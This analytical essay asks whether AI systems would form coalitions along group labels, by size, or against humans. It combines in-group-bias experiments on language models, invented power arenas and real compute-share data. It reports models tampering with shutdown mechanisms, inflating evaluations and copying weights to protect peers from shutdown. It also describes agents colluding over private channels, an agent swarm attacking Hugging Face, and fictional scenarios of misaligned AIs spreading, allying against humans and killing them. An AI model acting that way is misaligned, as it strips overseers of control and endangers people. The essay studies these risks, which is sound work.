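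Chen objects that in these designs an agent gives up nothing by favouring its own group, because it divides ten points between two other agents and can't keep any. To test whether this matters, Chen placed eight agents in two arbitrary groups and had them play ten rounds of dividing points. Each agent then made a series of single decisions, which differed only in whether it saw the labels, the record of earlier rounds, or both. Chen ran about 4,400 of these eight-agent societies in all, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

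When GPT-4.1 mini could not keep any points for itself, a group label alone led it to give 6.2 points more to its own group's member than to the other group's. When it could keep points, the gap fell to 1.8. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a large label effect in the first version, the median gap fell from about six points to about two in the second. Even deleting the sentence that told the agent it would "receive nothing either way" cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter. The version in which models cannot keep points seems to prompt them to act out group loyalty.

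History mattered more when giving had a cost. For 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, seeing ten rounds in which groups favoured their own members raised favouritism by between about 3.5 and eight points, and the agents also favoured strangers with the same label. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. When the invented history showed the group sharing equally, favouritism fell almost to zero. When it showed the group favouring the other side, agents in all 15 models did the same. When an individual's record contradicted the group's, 11 models judged the individual on their own record, and the four smallest used the group's.

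Chen concludes that apparent group loyalty is mostly conformity to observed behaviour. The scripted histories support this well, because they changed only the behaviour and kept the labels the same. The size of the effect is less certain. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history entirely in GPT-4.1 mini, although it persisted under every wording in the nine stronger models.

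Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no favouritism. Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies. This could mean that favouritism will fade as models improve. However, Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented history of polarisation between the groups, so a model that is neutral by default may not stay neutral in a polarised setting.

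Refusals can also distort such tests. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B declined to divide resources by group in 23.8% of trials in one condition when it had no persona. With either an agreeable or a disagreeable persona, it refused in at most 2.5% of trials. Researchers who analysed only the completed trials would be comparing different samples.

Personas can also be a basis for groups. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B invented biographies and showed them two peers, one with a similar biography and one with a different one. Both peers gave wrong answers to a question that the model had already answered correctly. The models adopted the similar peer's wrong answer much more often, and this preference grew as the biographies became more alike. When the researchers removed only the biographies,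 the bias fell towards zero. A persona takes one paragraph to write, so groups based on personas are easy to form and just as easy for outsiders to join.

### AIs and humans

AIs could form a united front against people only if their identity as AIs were salient. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested this with 64 agents in two groups. Agents chose from 13 ways to divide points between two others, ranging from very favourable to one to very favourable to the other, with fairly equal splits in the middle.

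When both groups consisted of agents, agents choosing between a member of their own group and a member of the other tended to favour their own. This bias was statistically significant under three different points schedules. When the researchers told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans, the bias disappeared, and the agents chose near the middle. This is the opposite of what would be expected if AI agents united against humans.

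Wang and colleagues suggest that agents learn a norm of consideration for humans in training, and that this norm holds back a general tendency to favour their own group. The tendency returned when agents were unsure that the others were human, or when an attacker planted a false belief that they weren't. The explanation is plausible, but the humans were only a line in the prompt, and Chen's objection about free choices applies here too.

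Soffer and colleagues found something similar with wrong answers. Models followed AI peers more often than unlabelled ones, but they did not discount human peers as they discounted the green group or a rival family. The researchers suggest that training may reward models for deferring to people, or that models may already assume unlabelled participants are human, in which case comparing human peers with unlabelled ones would hide a difference.

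Other evidence is mixed. A 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Walter Laurito and colleagues reports that language models favour text written by language models. But Cassel and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that most model-based agents send less money to AI partners than to humans in a trust game. Of these two behaviours, only trusting a partner with money resembles an alliance.

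Models do not treat all AIs alike. When Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to design experiments that might distress 66 other models, it voiced more concern for larger models. When asked to make a false promise to a very small one, it reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". A category whose members rank one another by size is a weak basis for solidarity, although human nations have held together despite worse divisions.

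### From favouritism to a bid for power

Most of these experiments measure whether AI systems favour a label, not whether they organise around it to win. A prompt makes one label prominent, and the experimenter looks for bias in points, praise or belief. No group has to assemble enough members to pass a threshold and then share what it has won. The elections run by Del Giudice and colleagues have thresholds but no winnings to share, while Chen's games offer winnings without requiring a group to reach a threshold.

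A few results bear on whether agents choose a group for its advantages. In one of Chen's follow-up tests, one group became richer than the other, and agents could move to it at no cost. They didn't move on their own, although many agents on the weaker models accepted when the richer group invited them. If identity were only a way to get a larger share, they should have moved without being asked. In another test, with GPT-4.1 mini, the three members of a minority responded more strongly to a history of favouritism than the nine members of the majority. That resembles the finding by Eifert and colleagues that small African ethnic groups identified no less strongly than large ones, and it doesn't fit a theory in which small groups look for a label that covers more people.

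Shared weights don't guarantee that AI systems will take the same side either. According to Cassel and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that groups of Claude agents colluded "almost immediately" when they had a private channel, but sabotaged one another when they had conflicting objectives. If that holds generally, models from the same lineage cooperate until they work for different customers, and a buyer's model may bargain against a supplier's model even if their weights are identical.

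Some studies find behaviour closer to resistance. *Peer Preservation*, a 2026 paper by Potter and colleagues that Cassel and colleagues summarise, found that all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown. Their methods included inflating its evaluations, tampering with the shutdown mechanism and copying out its weights against the operators' intentions. This is much more serious than giving a peer extra points, and it suggests that AIs might cooperate against a human decision even with no prize to share.

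In July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents acted together in an attack on the company Hugging Face. An August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the agents' test was scored, and reported that the agents joined from "a general inclination to help their peers". Cassel and colleagues note that some agents risked their own scores to try out techniques for the others, and that they may have regarded the whole swarm as themselves. On either reading, the agents were cooperating on a task they already shared, rather than choosing among rival labels to find a winning one.

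To test the size argument, researchers would need to give each agent two labels, say a family and a colour, that divide the group differently. The agents would vote on a prize that only the winners could share, and they would have to give something up to support their own side. The researchers would then raise the number of votes needed to win without changing the labels. If agents follow whichever label the prompt makes prominent, the factions should stay the same. If they organise by size, the factions should switch from one label to the other, as Zambian candidates changed constituencies when the government banned rival parties. Shuffling the labels halfway through would also be worthwhile, since a false family name has so far been enough to change the factions.

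## Worked example: AI systems in five arenas

None of the experiments on language models had both a winning threshold and a prize that only the winners could share, so this example uses an invented world with both. Suppose it has five AI firms, three in nation 1 and two in nation 2, whose systems together hold 100 points of power.

| Firm | Nation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 24 (lineages of 14 and 10) |
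| Birch | 1 | 21 |
| Cedar | 1 | 15 |
| Dogwood | 2 | 24 |
| Elm | 2 | 16 |

A point might stand for computing capacity, money or weapons. A coalition wins an arena if it has more than half of the points there. Its members divide the prize in proportion to their points, so they each get more from a smaller coalition, as long as it still wins. Everyone is loyal at first, and nobody can change labels to join the winners. The size argument needs conditions like these, but AI systems may not meet them.

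### Inside one firm and one country

In arena 1 the prize is control of Ash's computers. The firm's name and nationality don't distinguish the contestants, who all share both. The lineage with 14 points has 58% of Ash's 24, so it wins alone and the lineage with 10 gets nothing. The winner keeps its majority unless it loses 2 of its 14 points.

Arena 2 contains all the AI systems in nation 1, and a coalition needs more than 30 of their 60 points. No firm can win alone, but any two can. Ash and Birch have 45 points, Ash and Cedar have 39, and Birch and Cedar have 36. Birch would get 58% of the prize with Cedar and 47% with Ash, while Cedar would get 42% with Birch and 38% with Ash. Birch and Cedar should therefore form a coalition without Ash, the largest firm.

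As in the parliament of five parties, this depends on partners sharing by size. If the firms could bargain freely over shares, all three pairs would be equally good guesses. In Nation 2, Dogwood has 24 of the 40 points, so it needs no partner.

If lineages can act separately from their firms, nation 1 has an even smaller winning coalition. Birch and the lineage that lost inside Ash together have 31 points, just enough to win. Birch would get 68% of the prize, and the lineage would get 32% instead of nothing. So a lineage that loses inside its firm has a motive to work with a rival firm. But it would have to take its points with it, which is doubtful while Ash's staff can switch it off.

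### All AI systems

Arena 3 contains all 100 points of AI power. The largest pair, Ash and Dogwood, has 48 points, so no two firms can win. Any three firms can win, because the other two have at most 48. There are ten such sets of three, and each needs all three members to win. The set with the smallest total is Birch, Cedar and Elm, with 52 points. Nation 1's three firms are another of the ten, with 60.

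Birch and Cedar would each get about 15% more from the coalition of 52 than from nation 1. But that coalition's members have no shared name, descend from different base models, answer to different governments and have little in common except being the three smallest firms. Nation 1 already has a name, a government and courts that could enforce a deal between its firms. By the arithmetic for joint labels, the coalition of 52 gives its members more only if organising it wastes less than about 13% of the prize.

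Its majority is also thin. If every coalition lost a tenth of its strength to desertion, this one would fall from 52 points to about 47 and lose, while nation 1 would fall from 60 to 54 and still win. Nation 1 is therefore the safer prediction unless Birch, Cedar and Elm have good reason to trust one another.

Ash has the most to gain from the national label. Birch and Cedar can shut it out at home, and the coalition of 52 also shuts it out, but if the contest is between nations, Ash is the largest member of the winning side and gets 40% of the prize. We should therefore expect Ash to insist that the contest is between nations. Dogwood is the same size but can't win this way, because nation 2 has only 40 points.

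### Adding humans

Arena 4 is the whole world. AI systems hold *a*% of all power and humans hold the other (100 − *a*)%. Suppose nation 1 has 60% of the AI power and 60% of the human power. The available labels are AI, human, nation 1, nation 2 and their overlaps, such as "nation 1's humans".

A label needs more than 50 points out of 100 to win.

- Nation 1 has 60 points whatever *a* is, so it can always win.
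- Humans have 100 − *a* points and can win if *a* is below 50.
- AIs have *a* points and can win if *a* is above 50.
- Nation 1's humans have 0.6 × (100 − *a*) points and can win if *a* is below 16.7.
- Nation 1's AIs have 0.6 × *a* points and can win if *a* is above 83.3.
- Nation 2 has 40 points, and neither of its overlaps can have more, so none of these can win.

The prediction is the smallest label that can win at each value of *a*.

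| AIs' share of all power (*a*) | Smallest winner | An example |
|---|---|---|
| below 16.7 | nation 1's humans | 54 points at *a* = 10 |
| 16.7 to 40 | nation 1 | 60 points |
| 40 to 50 | humans | 55 points at *a* = 45 |
| 50 to 60 | AIs | 55 points at *a* = 55 |
| 60 to 83.3 | nation 1 | 60 points |
| above 83.3 | nation 1's AIs | 54 points at *a* = 90 |

Nation 1's humans are the pivot while AIs hold less than half of all power. When they cannot win alone, they can join either the AIs of their own country, who have 0.6 × *a* points, or the humans of nation 2, who have 0.4 × (100 − *a*). They prefer the smaller group because it takes less of the prize. At *a* = 30 the local AIs have 18 points and the foreign humans have 28, so nation 1's humans choose the AIs. The two groups are equal at *a* = 40, and above that nation 1's humans choose the foreign humans, who then have fewer points.

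Once AIs hold more than half, nation 1's AIs become the pivot and make the same comparison. At *a* = 70, they do better by sharing with their human compatriots, who hold 18 points, than with foreign AIs, who hold 28, even though the AIs of both nations together could easily defeat all the humans.

AI against human is therefore the main line only when power is nearly even, with *a* between 40 and 60. Outside that range the winning coalition always has a national boundary. This isn't necessarily good for humans, because if *a* is above 83.3, nation 1's AIs take everything and exclude all humans as well as the foreign AIs.

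If AIs gradually became more powerful, a human in nation 1 would be on the winning side until *a* reached 50, on the losing side from 50 to 60, and on the winning side again until 83.3. This reversal results only from treating each value of *a* as a new contest with a new prize. AIs that had won at *a* = 55 might not allow another contest, and people who expected to lose at *a* = 50 would have a reason to act before then.

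#### Allowing for desertion and joint labels

The AI–human line is also fragile when *a* is near 50, because the winning side then has barely more than half and a few deserters would defeat it. Suppose again that every coalition loses a tenth of its strength. A coalition then needs more than 55.6 points to be sure of keeping a majority. Humans are the smallest winner only when *a* is between 40 and 44.4, and AIs only when it is between 55.6 and 60. Between 44.4 and 55.6, where power is most evenly balanced, the predicted coalition is nation 1.

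The danger of a fight also counts against a coalition of all AIs. At *a* = 55 it gives each member 9% more than nation 1 would, but it faces opponents with 45 points instead of 40. If the stronger opposition raises the expected loss from war by about 8% of the prize, the gain disappears.

The result also depends on excluding joint labels. "AI or nation 2" covers everyone except nation 1's humans, and at *a* = 20 it has 52 points against nation 1's 60. It is smaller than nation 1 whenever *a* is between 16.7 and 33.3. Likewise, "human or nation 2" is smaller than nation 1 when *a* is between 66.7 and 83.3. These coalitions are harder to organise than a nation but easy to imagine because they bring together everyone who would lose if one group within nation 1 ruled alone.

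At *a* = 30, an alliance of nation 1's humans with nation 2's AIs would be even smaller, with 54 points, but it would be hard to name it or explain why its members belonged together. An analyst who allowed every possible combination would predict nation 1 only when *a* is exactly 50.

### A two-thirds threshold

Arena 5 is the same world, except that a coalition needs more than two-thirds of all power to win. This might be the right threshold if defenders have an advantage, so that a bare majority can't force the rest to submit.

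Nation 1 has only 60 points, so it can no longer win, and neither can its humans or its AIs alone. The only labels that can win are "human", when *a* is below 33.3, and "AI", when *a* is above 66.7. Between those values, no single label wins.

This is nearly the reverse of arena 4, where the threshold is a majority and the AI–human line matters when power is almost even. With a two-thirds threshold, the line matters when power is lopsided, because being an AI is then the only membership large enough to be useful. At *a* = 70, raising the threshold from half to two-thirds changes the prediction from nation 1 to AIs united against humans.

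At middle values of *a*, winning coalitions have to be mixed. At *a* = 50, nation 1 has 30 points of humans and 30 of AIs, and nation 2 has 20 of each. No two of these four blocks reach 66.7, so a winning coalition needs at least three, and any three include both humans and AIs and members of both nations. The smallest such coalition has 70 points and leaves out either nation 1's humans or nation 1's AIs. If nobody can assemble three blocks, whoever already controls the prize keeps it.

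Nation 2's position improves too. Its 40 points were useless under majority rule, but any group with more than a third can now stop everyone else from winning.

### Changing nation 1's share

The 60% figure was arbitrary. If nation 1 has *n*% of both kinds of power and the threshold is again a majority, the range in which the main line is AI against human depends on *n*.

| Nation 1's share (*n*) | AI against human is the main line when *a* is between | Width in points |
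|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 and 100 | 100 |
| 51 | 49 and 51 | 2 |
| 60 | 40 and 60 | 20 |
| 70.7 | 29.3 and 70.7 | 41 |
| 80 | 37.5 and 62.5 | 25 |
| 90 | 44.4 and 55.6 | 11 |

At 50%, neither nation 1 nor any overlap has a majority, so "human" or "AI" is the only label that can win. At 51%, nation 1 has a majority so small that it is almost always the best choice. As nation 1 grows further, it becomes less attractive because it contains more people and systems than it needs to win, and the range for the AI–human line, which runs from 100 − *n* to *n*, widens.

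This continues until *n* reaches about 70.7%. Above that, nation 1's humans or nation 1's AIs can often win without their compatriots, and the range shrinks again. (The turning point is where *n*, written as a fraction, satisfies *n*² = ½.)

The first row also applies to any world of many countries where none has half of all power. No national label can win a majority there, so the size argument predicts humans against AIs at every value of *a*. This prediction is not very informative when *a* is small. At *a* = 5, uniting all humans would exclude only 5 points, so it would raise each member's share by about 5% and might not be worth the effort. A smaller winning coalition would require an alliance of countries, and alliances are not among the labels allowed here.

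Changing *n* also matters under the two-thirds threshold. If nation 1 has 75% of both kinds of power, it can win at every value of *a*, which closes the gap in the middle where no group could win. Humans are the smallest winning group only when *a* is between 25 and 33.3, and AIs only when it is between 66.7 and 75.

### Real shares by country

The closest real measure of AI power is computing capacity, or compute, meaning the chips that AI systems train and run on. The research institute Epoch AI publishes several estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by the company that owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a count, based on customs records, by the country where the chips end up. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs data, adds China's share of the number of chips.

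Other sources count machines or sites instead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) adds up the performance of several hundred large systems. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University report that counts AI computing hubs by the nationality of the company running them.

| What is in the count | United States | China | Source |
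|---|---|---|---|
| compute by destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| compute by destination, first half of 2026 | 78% | not given | 何 |
| number of AI chips | not given | about 18% | 何 |
| performance of known AI supercomputers, early 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five largest firms) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| computing hubs by operator | 87 hubs, about two-thirds | 39 hubs, about 30% | GZERO Media |

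The American share is larger than the invented 60% on every measure, and close enough to two-thirds that the choice of measure matters under the higher threshold. China's share ranges from 5% to about 30%. It has a larger share of the chips than of the compute because many of its chips are less powerful.

The owners' figure of 5% also leaves out smuggled chips and foreign computers that Chinese firms rent. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include smuggled and rented chips and estimates a total equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. That is about 14% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch estimates chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, if the two figures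 cover roughly the same period. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also use Epoch's data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

Only about 18% of the world's compute is outside the United States and China. According to GZERO Media, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, has invited countries such as India, Brazil and Canada to pool their compute in a "third way". By the size argument, such a group can't win a contest over compute, though it might have some leverage. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) instead urge democracies to build AI infrastructure together. On these figures, the United States already has a majority without its allies, so a coalition of democracies would be oversized. It could still make sense if the allies supply something other than chips.

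Arena 4 also assumes that nations have equal shares of both kinds of power, which is unlikely in reality. Suppose that nation 1 has 75% of AI power, roughly the American share of compute, but only 25% of human power. Its total is 25 + 0.5 × *a* points. When *a* is above 50, this total is a majority but smaller than *a*, so nation 1 is a smaller winning coalition than all the AIs together. When *a* passes 66.7, nation 1's AIs can win alone. In this version the theory never predicts a united front of AIs.

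When *a* is below 50, humans have a majority, and so does the rest of the world as a whole. The rest of the world is the smaller majority, but it includes nearly 200 governments and would be hard to organise. If it can't act as one, the predicted division is humans against AIs at every value of *a* below 50.

### Real shares by firm

At the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, close to the 24 points of Ash and Dogwood. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

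But the companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them to develop AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the chips five American developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
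| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

These shares are close to the invented ones, but all five developers are in one country. If they were the only contestants, the smallest winning coalition would be Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, with 52%, leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic.

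The prediction depends on which compute we count. Cloud companies such as Microsoft also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own computers for their own customers. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that including this compute would raise each developer's total by roughly 25%. If the contest is between lineages, this compute should count because it runs copies of the same models. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have 53% between them and would form the smallest winning coalition without the other three. Shifts within the uncertainty intervals can change the result in the same way.

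The five developers don't make up the whole arena either. You puts OpenAI at 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and all five together at probably less than half. Much of the rest may run open-weight models, which anyone can download, or systems that generate images or recommend posts. No count of compute by lineage covers all of these, so arena 3 has no real counterpart yet.

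The shares may become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of working compute. As an illustration, You calculates that if they had 20% and grew a third faster than the world, they would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. The Chinese news item *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, from 华尔街见闻, reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects them to control most available compute by 2028. Both projections depend on continued heavy spending.

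Suppose two giants did reach 40% each and three smaller firms had 8%, 7% and 5%. The smallest winning coalition would be one giant plus the 7% and 5% firms, with 52%. The small firms would matter more than their size suggests, because each giant would need some of them to avoid sharing equally with the other.

### Why chips are a poor measure of power

Which side a chip counts for depends on who can cut off access to it. Anthropic rents a whole data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its rival SpaceXAI, and it also rents from Google. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts rented compute for the developer that uses it, which makes sense for measuring research. In a serious contest, however, the owner might switch the machines off, and they would then count for the owner or for nobody.

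The location of the chips also matters, because a government can seize what is on its territory. But a chip in one country can belong to a firm from another and run a third country's model. Pilz and colleagues warn that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who uses it, since customers can rent many of them remotely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that American companies often build data centres abroad, so its figures by owner don't show which country the chips are in.

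Data on location also cover only part of the total. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers 10% to 20% of global AI supercomputer capacity, though they think the distribution is broadly representative. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch's list of more than 60 giant sites, including some under construction, corresponds to about 27% of deployed compute. Three of the top 60 are in China.

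Much of the compute also isn't running AI systems that could join a coalition. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a large part of its own to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Counting those chips as AI power would greatly overstate it.

#### Which chips, for which task

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the H100 equivalents in these estimates are calculated by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. This leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for running AI agents.

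Epoch has since estimated capacity for running agents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimates, gives the share of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips as 50% of peak performance but about 73% of the capacity for agents. A coalition that owned every Blackwell chip and no others would fall just short of a majority by the first measure and pass the two-thirds threshold by the second. The second measure isn't reliable enough to settle the matter, because when Epoch checked it by running the model Kimi K3, one of the newest Blackwell systems reached only about half of the predicted throughput.

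The figures also go out of date quickly. According to the same report, the peak performance of all the AI chips sold so far grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. A firm that started with 24% of the total and bought nothing that year would have ended with about 9%. So an analyst who uses shares from the end of 2025 to predict a contest in 2027 also needs a forecast of who will buy chips. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that sales measured in computing power had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

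Owning many chips does not make a country or firm independent, either. Almost all AI compute depends on a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If that supply stopped, existing chips would keep working, but nobody could replace them at the usual rate. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the chip supply as the United States. An invented world that gives every firm a fixed number of points leaves out this dependence on supply.

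The most serious gap is that none of these data give a value for *a*, which decides the outcome in arenas 4 and 5. Compute can be compared between AI firms, but there is no common unit for comparing it with votes, armies, police forces or the authority to sign a contract. It is also unclear whether the chips should count towards the AIs' side at all. As long as people can disconnect a data centre, its power is mostly theirs, and *a* is close to zero however many chips there are. If people lost that control, *a* would rise even if the number of chips and their owners stayed the same.

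## When the size argument does not carry over to AI systems

The five invented arenas treated AI systems much like voters, giving each a fixed weight and a short list of labels. Better data on compute would improve the numbers, but the size argument also depends on assumptions about whoever forms the coalitions, and some of these may not hold for software. People who disagree about which side AI systems would take are often disagreeing about one of these assumptions.

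### Coalitions without a name

Mass coalitions need labels because their leaders can't list every member, but AI systems may not have this problem. A million running copies could in principle exchange offers, sign an agreement cryptographically and keep a complete list of the signatories. The list would also exclude outsiders better than a religion does, since nobody can get onto it by converting. The coalition of Birch, Cedar and Elm, which seemed hard to organise because its members had no common name, might then be as easy to form as a national one.

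If so, the size argument would be better at predicting the size of the winning coalition but much worse at predicting its members. About 10²⁹ coalitions of 51 are possible among 100 equal systems, and the size argument gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Those left out could also keep making better offers, as in the five-player games of Riker's critics. The economist Robin Hanson expects something like this in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a world run by "ems", software copies of particular human brains. He thinks shifting coalitions of ems may dominate the politics of firms and cities, with lobbying and constant change using up a lot of resources, and that ems may try many policies to limit these coalitions.

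The best reply is that individual copies don't last long enough to be partners. The shipping company may start a new copy of its purchasing model for every order and close it minutes later, so a list of running copies would be out of date before anyone had divided a prize. A partner has to last as long as the agreement does, which suggests that the partners would be sets of weights, firms or whoever controls the machines, all of which already have names.

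In the experiments by Del Giudice and colleagues, agents also formed factions around family names or colours when they could see them, but formed hardly any without them. Those agents had nothing to divide, so better negotiators with a real prize might behave differently. The attack on Hugging Face is a small piece of evidence for coalitions that don't form around a name. About 700 agents joined it and about 500 did not, although all of them came from one developer, so the firm's name can't explain who took part.

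### Why rival systems might all join

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* imagines several superintelligent systems, none far ahead of the others, whose human supervisors try to play them off against one another. The humans hold resources that all the systems want. Any system could offer to include the humans in a deal, but the essay argues that none would, because each extra party would leave less for the rest.

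The size principle also counts against letting in every AI. If six of ten equal systems are enough to win, for example, it counts against a coalition of all ten.

There are still two reasons why the six might share with the other four. The first is secrecy. While people control the machines, an excluded system can warn people about a conspiracy, so the conspiracy has to include every system that might notice it. The threshold is then the number of potential informers, which could be much larger than the number needed to win a fight. The second reason is that, according to the essay, very capable systems would reason alike. If all ten reach the same conclusion about whom to include, and nothing singles out a particular six, the obvious choice is to include all ten. This reason is weaker because a rule such as "the six with the most compute" would single out six.

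The essay's main argument concerns colonial powers that bargain more often with each other than with the locals. It gives the example of a tribe that tries to play two of these powers off against each other. The tribe loses because one power learns of its offer to the other and makes that power a better offer, in meetings the tribe doesn't attend.

The story assumes that the tribe has no representative who can keep up, but humans with even one capable and loyal AI system would have one. So the prediction of a united front depends both on every powerful system being misaligned and on humans holding what all of them want.

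The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Potter and colleagues found that all eight models they tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, as members of a united front would need to do. But groups of Claude agents reportedly sabotaged one another when their objectives conflicted, and the essay's AIs start with conflicting objectives. None of these systems was nearly powerful enough to gain what the essay's AIs would gain by cooperating.

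### Groups that can copy themselves

Posner could treat the number of Chewas as fixed because nobody can produce new adult voters before an election, although Banda tried to relabel existing ones. An AI lineage can add copies as fast as it can find computers to run them. If every copy had a vote, a lineage with *g* of the *N* votes could win a majority by adding more than *N* − 2*g* copies. With 30 of 100 votes, it would need 41 more copies, giving it 71 of 141 votes.

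Its rivals could do the same, so counting copies would soon be pointless. Hanson concludes that "one em one vote" works badly. He thinks votes weighted by speed are feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so an owner who splits one machine among three copies gets three slow voters with the same combined weight as before. Votes weighted this way measure hardware, as the points in the invented arenas did.

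Control of hardware can change quickly, even though nobody can copy hardware overnight. In *AI 2027*, a forecast the AI Futures Project wrote as a story, an American president uses a defence law to sell most of the rival firms' computers to the leading firm, the fictional OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario written with the same group, a misaligned system called Agent-4 grows by finding hosts. It lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, later posts them on public websites, and offers its services to several dozen governments. More than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil and India, start to run it. One reader objected that the scenario doesn't specify when control of resources passes from companies to AIs. Another replied that this happens when enough military force is loyal to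 an AI to stop anyone else taking those resources. Until then, a lineage can be large and still depend on its hosts.

Copying also changes how much an extra member reduces the other members' shares. Every additional Catholic in the invented province wants a job of his own. Two copies that want the same factory built don't need separate shares, so a lineage of a million copies may have only one claim on the prize. The incentive to keep a coalition small then applies to the number of different goals in it rather than the number of members. By that measure, a coalition of two lineages with a million copies each would be smaller than one of five single systems that want different things.

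#### Clans of copies

Hanson predicts that all the copies of one person would form a "clan", and that ems would trust their clans more than we trust our families or even identical twins. Clans would borrow money, negotiate over pay and take part in politics as units. He expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages, so no clan would normally be big enough to run a city alone, and clans would form coalitions. Today's leading language models come from far fewer developers, so a single lineage could more easily hold a majority in some arena.

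This prediction rests on the assumption that a shared origin produces loyalty. That is plausible for ems, which are human minds with the same memories up to the moment of copying, but less obviously true of language models, which have no experience of family life.

Hanson also gives a reason to doubt that clans would dominate. In his blog post *Cooperate or Specialize*, he points out that farming societies relied heavily on family clans and that industrial economies suppressed them. Clans cooperated well, but they encouraged nepotism and discouraged people from moving to new cities and jobs. He expects firms and cities run by ems to be wary of clans for the same reasons and to avoid depending too heavily on any one. In the book, he adds that most ems would feel secure in their clan and put their energy into identifying with their job and team.

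The experiments fit this second picture better. In tests by Cassel and colleagues, Claude and Gemini favoured their own families only modestly, and Claude followed a false family name as readily as a true one. Copies with conflicting tasks worked against each other, so an employer who wants to weaken a lineage may only need to give its members different jobs.

### When the dispute is about values

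Winners have an incentive to keep their coalition small only if the prize is one they can divide. Suppose one system wants to preserve the oceans and another wants to fill them with data centres. The first system loses nothing by gaining an ally that also wants to preserve the oceans, and a system that doesn't want this is no use to it as an ally. The systems would then organise by values, and the size of each side would only help to predict who wins.

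*AI 2027* is the most detailed case for the opposite view, that AI systems with different values could settle by dividing resources. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and its system, Agent-5, becomes extremely powerful. China's leading system, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals. The two agree to support each other's interests against the humans, and then propose a peace treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 inherits the values of the two AIs, though people believe it will serve America and China, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

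In the other ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and its researchers eventually build a system, Safer-4, that is loyal to its American overseers. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4 and the Americans are stronger, so they get the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. It would also accept the overthrow of the Chinese government in return for a few percent more.

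The same rival systems therefore join together against humans in one ending, and side with some Americans against China's rulers in the other. The endings differ because of one system's loyalty, not because any group changed size. In terms of the tribe story, the Americans in the second ending have a representative in the negotiations, while the Chinese only think they do.

Both bargains work because the systems divide raw materials and don't have to agree on what to do with them. DeepCent-2 hardly cares what happens on Earth, so it can give up its claim for little in return. Two systems that both cared about Earth, and wanted different things there, would find it harder to settle. The essay on allied AIs suggests that they could do so by building a successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own. They could then divide influence over the successor, and adding a third system to the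 agreement would reduce the weight of the other two, just as an extra voter reduces everyone's share of the jobs.

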